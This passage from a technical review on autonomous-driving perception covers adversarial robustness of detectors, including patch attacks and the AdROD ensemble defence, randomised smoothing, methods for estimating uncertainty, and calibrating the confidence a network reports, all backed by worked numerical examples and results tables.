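| Original network | 84.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Plain adversarial training | 61.7 | 46.4 | 32.0 |
| Anchored | 71.9 | 46.1 | 22.8 |

Training with the anchor keeps clean accuracy ten points higher than plain training and is no less robust to the weaker attack, but plain training is clearly better against the stronger one. Kira and colleagues had decided beforehand to lose at most five points of accuracy on their validation photos. No version from plain training met that limit, while the anchored version lost 4.6 points.

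The limit did not hold elsewhere. The anchored network lost only 1.6 points on one test collection, but it lost 17 and 21 on the two with large changes in season and light. Retraining without any attacks accounted for 6.5 of the 17 points, so most of that loss came from training against attacks. The losses were largest in unfamiliar conditions, which a car also has to handle. A team that hardens a network against attacks therefore needs to repeat its weather tests afterwards.

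### Why stickers are a different problem

A budget of 8/255 describes an attacker who can change every pixel of the digital image by a barely visible amount. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who instead attach or project a pattern onto a sign, a person or a car. They can't alter the whole image, but they can make a large change to a small part of the scene. Training against small changes across the whole image gives no assurance against this kind of attack.

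A printed pattern has to work at changing distances, angles and light levels. Wu and colleagues drove a camera towards a stop sign with an adversarial patch on it. The patch had no effect on an undefended detector from 20 to 12 m away, but succeeded in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 m and in all frames between 8 and 4 m.

Engineers can train on patches instead, but they have to guess which ones. The table's third column is for a detector trained on patched stop signs, and the last is for AdROD, Wu and colleagues' own defence. The patches were added digitally, and each figure is the share of images in which the attack succeeded.

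| Target and patch | Undefended | Trained on stop-sign patches | AdROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 73% | 19% | 20% |
| Person, rectangular patch | 69% | 68% | 17% |
| Person, square patch | 59% | 65% | 9% |
| Traffic light, wide patch | 73% | 48% | 20% |
| Car, patch in a fixed position | 91% | 61% | 25% |

The stop-sign training worked on stop signs, helped somewhat with cars and traffic lights, and did nothing for people.

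Detectors are harder to defend than classifiers. A classifier gives one answer per image, so several classifiers can vote. A detector scores many candidate boxes, and an attack succeeds if it lowers the confidence of the right box, changes its class or shifts it off the object. Lowering the confidence threshold recovers hidden objects but also lets in false alarms, which tend to have low confidence too.

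### AdROD, an ensemble that changes with every frame

AdROD is designed to make the attacker's target unpredictable. A small generator network turns random numbers into slight changes to the weights of a trained detector, producing ten different detectors for each frame. Each detector receives the image with its pixels shuffled within 4 × 4 blocks, in a pattern set by the same random numbers. Wu and colleagues trained the system on clean images only, so it does not depend on assumptions about the attacker's patches.

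On stop signs, changing the weights cut the attack's success rate from 73% to 61%, shuffling cut it to 50%, and doing both cut it to 20%. However, keeping every box that any of the ten detectors produced reduced mAP50 on clean images from 0.562 to 0.424.

AdROD therefore keeps only the boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5, plus the ten lower-confidence boxes on which the detectors disagree most. It uses disagreement because a patch tends to hide an object from only some of the detectors, whereas the detectors tend to agree about ordinary false alarms. AdROD then merges the remaining boxes with the original detector's boxes. This brings mAP50 back to 0.541, about the same as the 0.539 of the detector trained on stop-sign patches.

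AdROD held up fairly well against an attacker who knew everything except the random numbers: the attack's success rate on stop signs rose from 20% to 26%. It did less well in an outside security challenge with a different camera, where a patch that fooled the undefended detector in 76% of cases fooled AdROD in 31%. AdROD does not defend against patterns that make the detector report objects that aren't there.

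Its main problem is speed. On a Jetson AGX Xavier, an embedded board from NVIDIA, the plain detector processes 66.9 frames a second. With the ensemble always on, the rate drops to 5.4. A car at 60 mph travels 0.4 m per frame with the plain detector and 5 m with the ensemble. A faster board would speed up both, but the defence would still need roughly twelve times as much computing as the plain detector.

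Wu and colleagues add a second mode that runs the ensemble only when needed. A tracker follows each detected object, and if one vanishes abruptly and stays missing for three frames, AdROD runs the generated detectors one after another until one finds it. This mode adds about 3% to the computation in normal operation and processes 13.9 frames a second under attack. It cannot recover an object that the patch has hidden from the start, because the tracker was never following it.

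In simulated approaches to a patched stop sign at up to 40 km/h (25 mph), the always-on ensemble never missed the sign, even at five frames a second. The on-demand mode missed it more often at 40 km/h when the frame rate fell to between five and ten, because the tracker had too few frames. The always-on ensemble may therefore be good enough for a stationary sign at city speeds. These trials provide little evidence about a pedestrian who steps into the road, or about driving on a motorway.

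Quantisation would add a complication. Engineers normally fix the rounding ranges before they install a network, but AdROD's weights change with every frame.

### A guarantee by voting

Every result so far depends on which attacks the researchers tried. Randomised smoothing instead gives a statistical guarantee, and unlike methods that calculate limits on each layer's output, it needs no knowledge of the network's internals. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes the standard version, which makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer.

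A small change to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote can change only by a limited amount. If the winning class gets at least a share *p* of the votes and the noise has standard deviation *σ*, then after a change of size *d*

*winner's share ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)*

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations (1.28 for 90%, 2.33 for 99%) and Φ turns it back. The winner keeps its majority as long as *d* is smaller than

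*R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)*

With *σ* = 0.5 and 90% of the votes, *R* is 0.64. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, where the full range from 0 to 255 counts as 1. A change of size 1 could alter a single value by 255 or a thousand values by about 8 each.

Cohen and colleagues correctly classified 49% of ImageNet test photographs with a guaranteed radius of at least 0.5, and 12% with a radius of at least 3. The larger radius required more noise, which lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 67% to 44%.

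Because *p* is estimated from a sample, a large radius needs many votes. Cohen and colleagues used 100 passes to guess the winner and 100,000 more to estimate its share, which keeps the chance of a false guarantee to at most 0.1% per image. The table multiplies the time for one forward pass by the number of passes, using 2.2 milliseconds for Karjol and Hanna's desktop GPU and 15 milliseconds for AdROD's plain detector on the Jetson board.

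| Result | Passes per frame | Desktop GPU | Embedded board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output | 1 | 2.2 ms | 15 ms |
| Vote without a radius | 100 | 0.22 s | 1.5 s |
| Vote with a guaranteed radius | 100,100 | 3.7 minutes | 25 minutes |

Processing the copies in batches would shorten these times, but not by enough. Six cameras at ten frames a second would need 6,000 passes a second for the 100-pass vote alone, about 90 times what the board can do. The vote also gives no answer when the result is too close, which happened for 12% of photographs with 100 passes and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can cause this even within the guaranteed radius.

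Engineers could calculate the radii in the laboratory, where time matters less. However, the guarantee applies only to the result of the vote, so it doesn't cover a car that runs the network once per frame. Rounding is less of an obstacle because the theorem holds for any network. If the votes come from the INT8 version, the guarantee applies to that version.

Stickers fall far outside these radii. A 40 × 40 pixel patch that changes each pixel by 100 has a size of about 16, even counting only one colour channel. Some defences offer guarantees against patches. ObjectSeeker, for example, runs the detector many times with different parts of the image covered. In Wu and colleagues' tests, it took 97 times as long as the plain detector, which would mean less than one frame a second on the Jetson board. The stop-sign patch still succeeded in 65% of images in those tests.

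## Training a network to report its uncertainty

The 100-pass vote in randomised smoothing is too slow for a car, and several standard ways of measuring uncertainty also need many forward passes. Other methods change the training so that a single pass gives a prediction and an estimate of its uncertainty. A single pass can capture data uncertainty fairly easily, but model uncertainty is harder, and researchers disagree about whether some single-pass methods measure it at all.

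### Predicting a variance

A network that estimates a quantity, such as the distance to a pedestrian, can have a second output for the variance of its error. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models* (2025) credits the usual loss, the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, to Nix and Weigend in 1994. If the network predicts a distance *μ* and a variance *σ²*, and the true distance is *y*, then

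*loss = (y − μ)² / 2σ² + ½ ln σ²*

Suppose the network predicts 20 m and the true distance is 23 m. The loss is 4.5 if *σ* is 1 m, 1.6 if it is 3 m and 2.3 if it is 10 m. The first term penalises overconfidence and the second penalises a large *σ*, so the loss is lowest when *σ* matches the actual error. Over many similar images, *σ²* settles near the average squared error, so the network learns to estimate its uncertainty without uncertainty labels.

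This loss can also reduce how much the network learns from difficult images if it marks them as uncertain. The gradient with respect to the distance estimate is the error divided by *σ²*, so a 3 m error has only a ninth as much influence when *σ* is 3 m as when it is 1 m.

The formula also assumes that errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Wu and Campbell (2025), in *Semantic and Feature Guided Uncertainty Quantification of Visual Localization for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this assumption for a system that finds a car's position by matching its camera image to a stored photograph. They trained a small network to predict the distribution of the position error, using drives along a 15 km route in sunshine, at night and in snow. In poor light and bad weather, the errors did not follow a normal distribution, and a mixture of several fitted better. The car uses the predicted distribution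 to reject implausible position measurements, so if the distribution is wrong, it will reject good measurements or accept bad ones.

The network learns to predict variance from its errors in training. For an unfamiliar object, *σ* is a guess, like the network's other outputs, and may be far too small, so this method captures only data uncertainty.

### Five networks and two doubtful objects

A deep ensemble consists of several networks of the same design, trained separately from different random starting weights. The networks tend to agree on inputs that resemble the training data and may disagree on others. In the car, every network processes every frame. Their weights stay fixed, unlike those of AdROD's detectors, which change to confuse an attacker.

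For a question with two answers, such as "pedestrian or not?", the entropy of a probability *p* is

*H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)*

The total uncertainty is the sum of the ensemble members' average entropy (data uncertainty) and their disagreement (model uncertainty). Here is the calculation for five members, first for a blurred figure and then for an object unlike anything in the training data.

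| | Blurred figure | Unfamiliar object |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of "pedestrian" | 0.58, 0.52, 0.50, 0.47, 0.43 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.55, 0.08, 0.02 |
| Average probability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total uncertainty | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit |
| Average entropy of the members | 0.99 bits | 0.46 bits |
| Disagreement | 0.01 bits | 0.54 bits |

A braking rule that used only the average probability would treat the two objects alike, although the next frame will probably clarify only the blurred one. Disagreement also fails to reveal errors that all members share. If all five gave a person in an odd costume a probability of 0.02, the disagreement would be zero even though the ensemble was wrong.

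For numerical outputs, variances take the place of entropies:

*total variance = average of the predicted variances + variance of the predicted values*

If five networks predict distances of 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 m, each with a variance of 1 m², the total variance is that 1 m² plus the 2 m² variance among the five predictions, or 3 m². This corresponds to a typical error of 1.7 m.

### Leaving dropout on

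Dropout switches off a random share of a network's activations at each training step, so the network doesn't depend on any one of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training. With Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on in the car, run the network on each image several times with different activations switched off, and treat the outputs like those of an ensemble. This method needs only one set of weights and little or no extra training.

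The method needs many passes. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) found that, on medical images, the benefit of adding passes began to shrink only after about 20 to 30. The method also tended to mark large regions as somewhat uncertain instead of locating the errors.

The thinned-out networks share nearly all their weights, so they may disagree too little. Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested this with classifiers trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, using pictures of house numbers as unfamiliar images. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 50%. Disagreement within a five-member ensemble scored 90%, while disagreement between ten dropout passes scored 51%.

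The total entropy of the ten dropout passes scored 89%, the same as the entropy of one ordinary network in a single pass, so the extra passes didn't improve the score for this purpose.

*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) weights a network's errors on recorded data using the network's uncertainty, to predict how well it will drive when its actions affect what happens next. The correlation between the weighted errors and the driving score was 0.69 with dropout and 0.80 with an ensemble.

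Special hardware can make repeated passes much faster. *Algorithm and Hardware Co-Design for Efficient Complex-Valued Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) describes a design for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. The FPGA completed three dropout passes of a small network in 0.70 milliseconds, compared with 9.65 milliseconds on a GPU. For a larger network, the times were 3.64 and 16.73 milliseconds. Neither network did a driving task, and both were small compared with a car's detector.

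### Several answers from one pass

Most of an ensemble's computation goes into extracting features such as edges and shapes from the image, and the members can share that work. Klein (2025) tested networks with one shared body and ten separate final layers, called heads, in the doctoral thesis *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*. Heads trained on the same features tend to become alike, so the training loss includes a repulsion term that penalises them for giving similar outputs on a set of extra images.

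The extra images must be unlike the training data, because repulsion on ordinary training images would make the network uncertain where it should be confident. In a test with handwritten digits, model uncertainty from the heads distinguished unfamiliar images from ambiguous digits with an AUROC of 96%, against 94% for five separate networks. Using small image patches as the extra images raised the AUROC to as much as 99%. Klein warns that the results depend on careful tuning. The heads also cannot disagree about anything that the shared body has discarded.

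*GroupEnsemble* (2026) applies a similar idea to DETR, a family of object detectors that search an image with a set of learned queries. It runs several groups of queries side by side, and each group produces a complete set of boxes. The spread between matching boxes shows how uncertain an object's position is.

Another approach starts from a Bayesian neural network, in which each weight is a bell curve with a mean and a variance. Such a network normally draws random weights for each of many passes. Klein instead used a probabilistic forward pass, which carries means and variances through the layers. For one weight *w* and one input *x*, assuming they are independent,

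*mean of the product = μ_w μ_x*

*variance of the product = σ_w² μ_x² + μ_w² σ_x² + σ_w² σ_x²*

and each unit adds these up over all its inputs. A weight of 2 ± 0.1 and an input of 3 ± 0.5 give a mean of 6 and a variance of 0.09 + 1 + 0.0025, or about 1.09. After each function that bends the distribution out of shape, the method substitutes a bell curve with the same mean and variance.

The bell curves distort the split between the two uncertainties. In an artificial example with high model uncertainty, they preserved total uncertainty but understated the model part by 44%. The method also needed a correction factor for its variances. It still detected unfamiliar images about as well as 30 random passes did.

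Klein timed these methods on two embedded ARM processors. The table shows how many milliseconds each method took to process 128 images of digits with LeNet-5, a very small image classifier.

| Method | Cortex-A72 | Cortex-A76 |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 8.2 | 2.6 |
| Shared body with ten heads | 7.9 | 3.0 |
| Ten separate networks | 81.7 | 25.5 |
| Probabilistic forward pass | 150.7 | 61.9 |

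The ten heads added almost no running time, but the single probabilistic pass took longer than ten ordinary ones. Klein reports that the probabilistic pass was up to 4,200 times faster than a Bayesian network with random weights, but that baseline ran in a research library, while a compiler optimised the new method for each processor. In another test, with batches of ten images on the Cortex-A72, the probabilistic pass took 10.0 milliseconds and an optimised ordinary pass took 0.75. Thirty ordinary passes would have taken about 23 milliseconds, so the speedup over an equally optimised baseline would probably be closer to twofold.

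### Evidential outputs, and whether they measure anything

An evidential network gives each class a number *α*, which is roughly a count of supporting examples. The probability of a class is its *α* divided by the sum of all the *α* values, and a larger sum means less uncertainty about that probability. For the classes "pedestrian" and "not a pedestrian", *α* = (50, 50) and *α* = (1, 1) both give a probability of 0.5, but the model uncertainty is 0.01 bits in the first case and 0.28 bits in the second. The car needs one forward pass and almost no extra memory.

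The objection is that training provides no information about how large the sum of the *α* values should be. For example, annotators might label certain blurred figures "pedestrian" half the time. A common evidential loss averages −ln *p* over the distribution of *p* that the *α* values define. For these figures, the loss is 1.00 at (1, 1) and 0.698 at (50, 50), and it approaches 0.693 as both values grow without limit. Increasing both values equally therefore always lowers the loss, however many such figures the network has seen.

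*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) concludes from theory and experiments that a broad class of these methods does not faithfully represent epistemic (model) uncertainty. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) discuss the opposite problem, that the reported model uncertainty may not disappear even with unlimited data. The two findings are compatible because developers often add a term to the loss to stop the evidence from growing, and the strength of that term, rather than the amount of data, can then determine how much uncertainty remains.

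Defenders reply that a rough signal can still be useful. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which concerns clicks on search results, accepts that its evidential loss does not in theory lead to the right distribution. It uses the output as a heuristic anyway, but adds a term that favours spread-out distributions and stops training early. Shen and colleagues agree that evidential methods can work well in practice, but say they do so despite poor uncertainty estimates. They found that adding real model uncertainty improved the results but required more computation.

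The reply is reasonable if the number is used as a warning signal. If tests show that it rises on unfamiliar objects, a car can use it to slow down. But engineers should not treat 0.28 bits as a measure of what the network has yet to learn. Bickford Smith and colleagues showed that ensemble disagreement is also only an estimate, but it at least comes from networks that learned different things.

### Distance from the training data

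A network's inner layers turn an image into a list of numbers, its features, and similar images usually get similar features. A large distance from all the training features therefore suggests an unfamiliar input. CRUISE, the sensor-fusion system by Wang, Xu and colleagues, computes this distance for each location on its bird's-eye map:

*initial uncertainty = smallest distance between the current features and the stored training features at that location*

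The program stores a quarter of the training examples for each sensor, choosing them by repeatedly adding the example furthest from those already stored. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, then refines the result, because a large distance can mean either a faulty sensor or a valid but new scene.

Distance from the training data can't reveal an unfamiliar object if the network gives it the same features as a familiar one. Some methods therefore constrain the layers during training to keep different inputs apart in feature space. Results vary widely. DDU measures how densely the training data fill the feature space around an input. In the digit test that Klein reports, it distinguished unfamiliar images from ambiguous digits almost perfectly (AUROC 99.96%). SNGP, another distance-based method, scored 74%, slightly less than an ordinary network.

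Wang, Xu and colleagues compared CRUISE with three simpler methods: dropout, random noise added during the passes, and LDU, a single-pass method that learns distances in feature space. The table shows accuracy on three driving datasets. The aiMotive scores are average precision for detected objects under simulated blur, bad exposure and lidar noise. The scores for the other two datasets measure how well the areas labelled by the network match the true ones.

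| Method | aiMotive | DeLiVER | MFNet | Seconds per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 63.5 | 43.6 | 58.6 | 0.56–0.60 |
| Added noise | 64.0 | 44.5 | 58.9 | 0.53–0.62 |
| LDU | 63.9 | 44.2 | 58.6 | 0.47–0.55 |
| CRUISE | 65.9 | 46.4 | 59.8 | 0.64–0.70 |

CRUISE was the most accurate and the slowest. On MFNet, the same network scored 58.5 without any uncertainty method, so dropout added almost nothing and CRUISE added 1.3 points. These scores measure whether uncertainty helped the system combine its sensors, but not whether the uncertainty was high in the right places.

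None of the four is fast enough for a fast-moving car. At 60 mph, a car travels 13 m in 0.47 seconds and 19 m in 0.70 seconds. CRUISE's times also come from a desktop GPU. Wang, Xu and colleagues attribute only 0.01 to 0.02 seconds of the delay to the vision-language model, which is surprisingly little because they count 3.0 trillion operations per sensor for that model and 1.2 trillion per frame for the rest of the perception network.

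### Distilling an ensemble into one network

With distillation, the ensemble runs on the training computer and the car runs only a student network. In the simplest version, the student learns to reproduce the ensemble's average probability. This loses the split between kinds of uncertainty, because the blurred figure and the unfamiliar object in the example above would both have a target of 0.50.

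The student therefore needs a target that includes the members' disagreement. One option is to have it output the *α* values of an evidential network and fit them to the members' predictions. This avoids part of the objection to evidential training, since the members provide real examples of spread. But such a student is hard to train. On CIFAR-10, it reached only 75% accuracy with the ordinary training schedule and needed a special one to reach 91%.

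Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues' credal ensemble distillation uses intervals instead. For each class, the target runs from the lowest to the highest probability that any member gives. That is 0.43 to 0.58 for the blurred figure and 0.02 to 0.95 for the unfamiliar object. The student learns the width of each interval and one representative probability, and

*model uncertainty = highest entropy within the intervals − lowest entropy within the intervals*

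This comes to 0.02 bits for the blurred figure and 0.86 bits for the unfamiliar object. The next table gives the results on CIFAR-10. The AUROC is based on model uncertainty, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images. The times are for the whole test set on a data-centre GPU.

| Network | Accuracy | AUROC | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-member ensemble | 93.5% | 90.0% | 11.1 s |
| Student with *α* values, special schedule | 91.1% | 90.9% | 2.2 s |
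| Student with intervals | 92.2% | 93.6% | 2.3 s |

The student with intervals detected unfamiliar images better than its teacher, the ensemble, which is surprising because it was trained to imitate the ensemble. This may be partly because Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues scored the ensemble with the ordinary entropy split and the student with intervals. The student did not match the ensemble's confidence calibration. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 1.5% for the ensemble and 6.7% for the student, which was slightly worse than for an ordinary network.

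Shrinking the network at the same time makes the task harder. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model*, explain that smaller networks tend to vary less, so copying each large member into a small one loses much of the disagreement. Their student instead learns a formula for generating members:

*output of one member = m(x) + s(x) · z*

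Here *m(x)* is the average output for image *x*, *s(x)* describes how the members spread around it, and *z* is a list of random numbers. The car computes *m* and *s* in one pass and can then generate many members with very little arithmetic by drawing new values of *z*. Park and colleagues report better uncertainty estimates than earlier distillation methods on several benchmarks.

The student learns how the ensemble members disagree only from the images used for distillation. If those images are all familiar, the members will mostly agree, and the student will get few examples of how to respond to an unfamiliar object. Park and colleagues' theory also supports using distillation images that resemble those the network will process in use.

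### Comparing the costs

The table shows how much training each method needs relative to one ordinary network. The figure for distillation is based on Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues' training times, where distilling five ensemble members took about as long as training them.

| Method | Training | Passes per frame | Memory for weights | Uncertainty captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted variance | About 1×, with a new loss | 1 | About 1× | Data |
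| Ensemble of five | 5× | 5 | 5× | Data and model |
| Dropout left on | About 1× | 10–30 | 1× | Both, but model uncertainty often too low |
| Shared body, several heads | Slightly over 1×, plus extra images | 1 | Slightly over 1× | Data and model |
| Probabilistic forward pass | Slower Bayesian training | 1, much slower than usual | 2× | Both, less clearly separated |
| Evidential outputs | About 1×, with a new loss | 1 | About 1× | Data, and a rough signal for model |
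| Feature distance | About 1×, sometimes with constrained layers | 1, plus a comparison | 1×, plus stored features or statistics | Mainly model |
| Distilled ensemble of five | About 10× | 1 | About 1× | Both, if the student learns them |

On the Jetson board from the AdROD tests, running the plain detector five times in a row would take 75 milliseconds. Twenty dropout passes would take 300 milliseconds, during which a car at 60 mph travels 8 meters.

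Most measurements on embedded boards come from tasks other than driving. *UfM* (2026) estimates indoor distances on NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Orin. With an ensemble of ten networks, measuring uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the running time, energy and memory, as expected when nine of the ten networks are there only to measure it. Memory is an even tighter limit on microcontrollers, the small chips that control individual devices. *TCUQ* (2025) compares uncertainty methods on such chips and omits timings for any method that does not fit in memory, a rule that also applies to its five-member ensembles.

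Several heads or a distilled student look like the best options for a detector that already uses most of the car's computing power. The evidence for both comes from classifiers of small images, but a detector must also estimate how uncertain each box's position is.

### Whether uncertainty improves the driving

An uncertainty estimate is useful to a car only if the driving system responds to it sensibly. *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a program that learned by trial and error to drive 150 m along a straight road in the CARLA simulator. The program controlled only the accelerator and brake, and had to avoid hitting other cars. The researchers hid some of these cars from it, in patterns that changed during the drive. One version received an exact signal showing which cars might be hidden,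 and another received no signal.

| With changing hidden cars | No signal | Exact signal |
|---|---|---|
| Runs completed | 58% | 33% |
| Average duration, in simulator steps | 3,818 | 2,516 |
| Share of actions that were braking | 70% | 57% |
| Average distance to the car in front | 38 m | 29 m |

Grabowsky and colleagues conclude that the informed program adapted to the situation and generally finished faster. It did respond to the signal. In one run, it closed the gap when only the car behind was hidden and dropped back when a car in front was hidden. But it completed far fewer runs, and since a collision ends a run early, the shorter average duration may partly reflect crashes.

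The reward may explain the result, because each metre of progress earned 3 to 5 points, while a collision lost 50 points plus whatever the rest of the drive would have earned. A program that learns when it can safely drive faster may use that information to gain time and accept more risk. The comparison also used only one selected program for each condition, so some of the difference may be due to luck in training. Real uncertainty estimates would be less accurate than the perfect signal in this test.

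An uncertainty estimate can also come from the planner itself. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025) introduces EnDfuser, which plans with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a trajectory in a few steps. From each camera and lidar frame, it produces 128 possible trajectories for the next two seconds. Despite the title, EnDfuser has only one trained planner, and the trajectories differ because they start from different noise. Their spread therefore shows the range of plans that are plausible according to the planner. Wintel and colleagues acknowledge that this spread cannot separate data uncertainty from model uncertainty.

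The method adds little running time because the compute-intensive processing of sensor data happens only once and the GPU computes all the trajectories in parallel. EnDfuser ran at 29 frames a second on a powerful desktop GPU, compared with 33 for TransFuser++, the system it builds on.

Wintel and colleagues added a rule that brakes the car when the variance of the planned speed exceeds 0.4. On LAV, a set of simulated routes in towns absent from the training data, the rule raised the driving score from 76.4 to 78.1 out of 100 and cut collisions with vehicles from 0.37 to 0.32 per kilometre. On Longest6, which has denser traffic, collisions dropped from 1.10 to 1.02 per kilometre, but the car ran out of time more often and the score fell from 62.6 to 61.9.

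These differences are small compared with the standard deviation of 4 to 6 points across repeated evaluations. Wintel and colleagues also report that the variance exceeded 0.4 in fewer than 0.001% of about 700,000 frames on Longest6, which is fewer than seven frames. Either the percentage is a misprint, or the rule acted so rarely that it can hardly explain the drop in collisions there.

The moments with the highest variance were mostly difficult situations. Of the top 100, 83 involved other road users, often at junctions or during lane changes, and 7 included a collision. In the other 17, Wintel and colleagues could see no reason for the planner's uncertainty.

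## Checking and correcting the confidence a network reports

A rule such as "brake when the variance exceeds 0.4" is useful only if the network's errors are larger when the variance is high. Engineers can check this on labelled images that the network did not train on. If the reported confidence is wrong, they can often correct it without retraining the network, but the correction may fail in conditions unlike those in the images.

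### Measuring calibration error

To measure confidence calibration, engineers group detections by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its detections that are correct. Here is an invented example with 1,000 detected boxes.

| Confidence | Boxes | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 300 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 200 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
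| 0.8–1.0 | 500 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of boxes:

*ECE = sum over groups of (group's share of boxes × |average confidence − share correct|)*

In the example, it is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.10.

A low ECE doesn't make the confidence informative. The detector is right about 650 of its 1,000 boxes, so if it gave every box a confidence of 0.65, its ECE would be zero, but a braking rule could not tell good boxes from bad ones. The Brier score penalises this:

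*Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²*

The outcome is 1 for a correct box and 0 for a false alarm, and a lower score is better. Giving every box a confidence of 0.65 results in a score of 0.228. The detector in the table scores 0.208 if each box is given its group's average confidence, and closing all three gaps would lower this to 0.198.

### Temperature scaling

Before a network reports a confidence, it computes a raw score *z*, which can be any number. Temperature scaling divides *z* by a constant *T*:

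*confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z/T))*

A *T* above 1 pulls every confidence towards 0.5. Engineers choose the *T* that gives the lowest loss on held-out images, without changing the network's weights. With several classes, they divide every class's score by *T*, so the most likely class stays the same.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that this was often enough. For one large network that sorts photographs into 100 classes, it cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. They suggest that such networks become overconfident because raising their confidence still lowers the training loss after they classify nearly all their training images correctly.

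In the example above, a *T* of 1.76 turns 0.92 into the correct 0.80 and 0.70 into 0.62. The ECE falls to 0.036. However, 0.50 stays at 0.50 for any *T*, although only 40% of those boxes are correct. Platt scaling can also correct this group because it adds a constant to the raw score. Isotonic regression is more flexible but needs more data. It fits a step function that never decreases, mapping stated confidence to observed accuracy.

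Temperature scaling keeps the boxes in the same order of confidence, but it changes which ones pass a fixed threshold. In *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026), a paper on drone detection, a *T* of 0.626 reduced the number of boxes above a confidence of 0.001 from 102,801 to 41,000. By the formula above, that threshold then removed every box whose original confidence was below 0.013. Tracking also became slightly less accurate. Anyone who rescales a detector's confidence therefore has to set its thresholds again.

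### Positions and missed objects

Calibration is harder to measure for a detector than for a classifier. Huseljic, Herde and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors*, point out that many detectors discard duplicate and low-confidence boxes, which affects any measurement of the rest.

A box can have the right class and still be a metre off. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, therefore also use a version of ECE that replaces the share correct with the average location quality:

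*location quality = 1 − (distance between the predicted and true centres ÷ 2 m)*

A box that is 0.5 m off counts as 0.75, and a false alarm counts as zero.

Missed objects are a worse problem because they have no box, and so no confidence. Karjol and Hanna's distilled detector missed over half of the labelled objects, and none of those misses would count towards its ECE. Raising the confidence threshold can lower the ECE while making the detector miss more people. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) notes that Kuzucu and colleagues had already criticised the usual detector tests for neglecting missed objects.

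### Training for calibration or correcting it later

Another approach is to add a calibration term to the training loss. Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Can We Trust You?*, compared this with later correction, using a lidar detector that predicted a variance for each value describing a box. Their loss was

*total loss = ordinary loss + λ × |predicted variance − squared error|*

where *λ* sets the strength of the new term. They trained and tested on cars from KITTI, a public driving dataset. The table shows the ECE for the object confidence alone, then averaged over that confidence and the six box values.

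| Method | Object confidence | All outputs |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.109 | 0.159 |
| Calibration loss | 0.101 | 0.115 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.041 | 0.059 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| Calibration loss and isotonic regression | 0.004 | 0.005 |

Correction after training worked much better than the calibration loss, but the loss also raised detection accuracy on moderately difficult objects from 78.3% to 81.8%. Many object trackers assume that errors in box position follow a bell curve, but errors corrected with isotonic regression no longer do.

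Corrections fitted on KITTI also cut the average ECE on nuScenes, which has different sensors, places and weather, from 0.218 to about 0.12. Refitting isotonic regression with just 1% of the nuScenes data cut it to 0.030, so fitting on a small sample from the new conditions reduced the error more than fitting on a large sample from KITTI.

Beemelmanns and colleagues repeated the comparison with a camera detector and a lidar detector on nuScenes. Two training-time methods left the camera detector slightly worse calibrated than ordinary training, at 9.3% and 9.6% against 8.6%. Both methods were designed for 2D images, but the detectors predicted 3D boxes. The table gives the ECE in percent for corrections applied after training, fitted separately for each class on clean data. The corrupted data contain simulated weather and sensor faults.

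| Correction | Camera, clean | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, clean | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.3 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 13.4 |
| Isotonic regression | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Isotonic regression with familiarity | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

Isotonic regression still removed much of the error on corrupted data, but the remaining error was more than twice as large as on clean data for the camera and almost four times as large for the lidar. Beemelmanns and colleagues write that, under corruption, correcting the confidence afterwards does little better than leaving it uncorrected. Their figures support this for the camera detector when one correction covers all classes (12.0% error with correction, 13.0% without), but not for the class-by-class corrections in the table.

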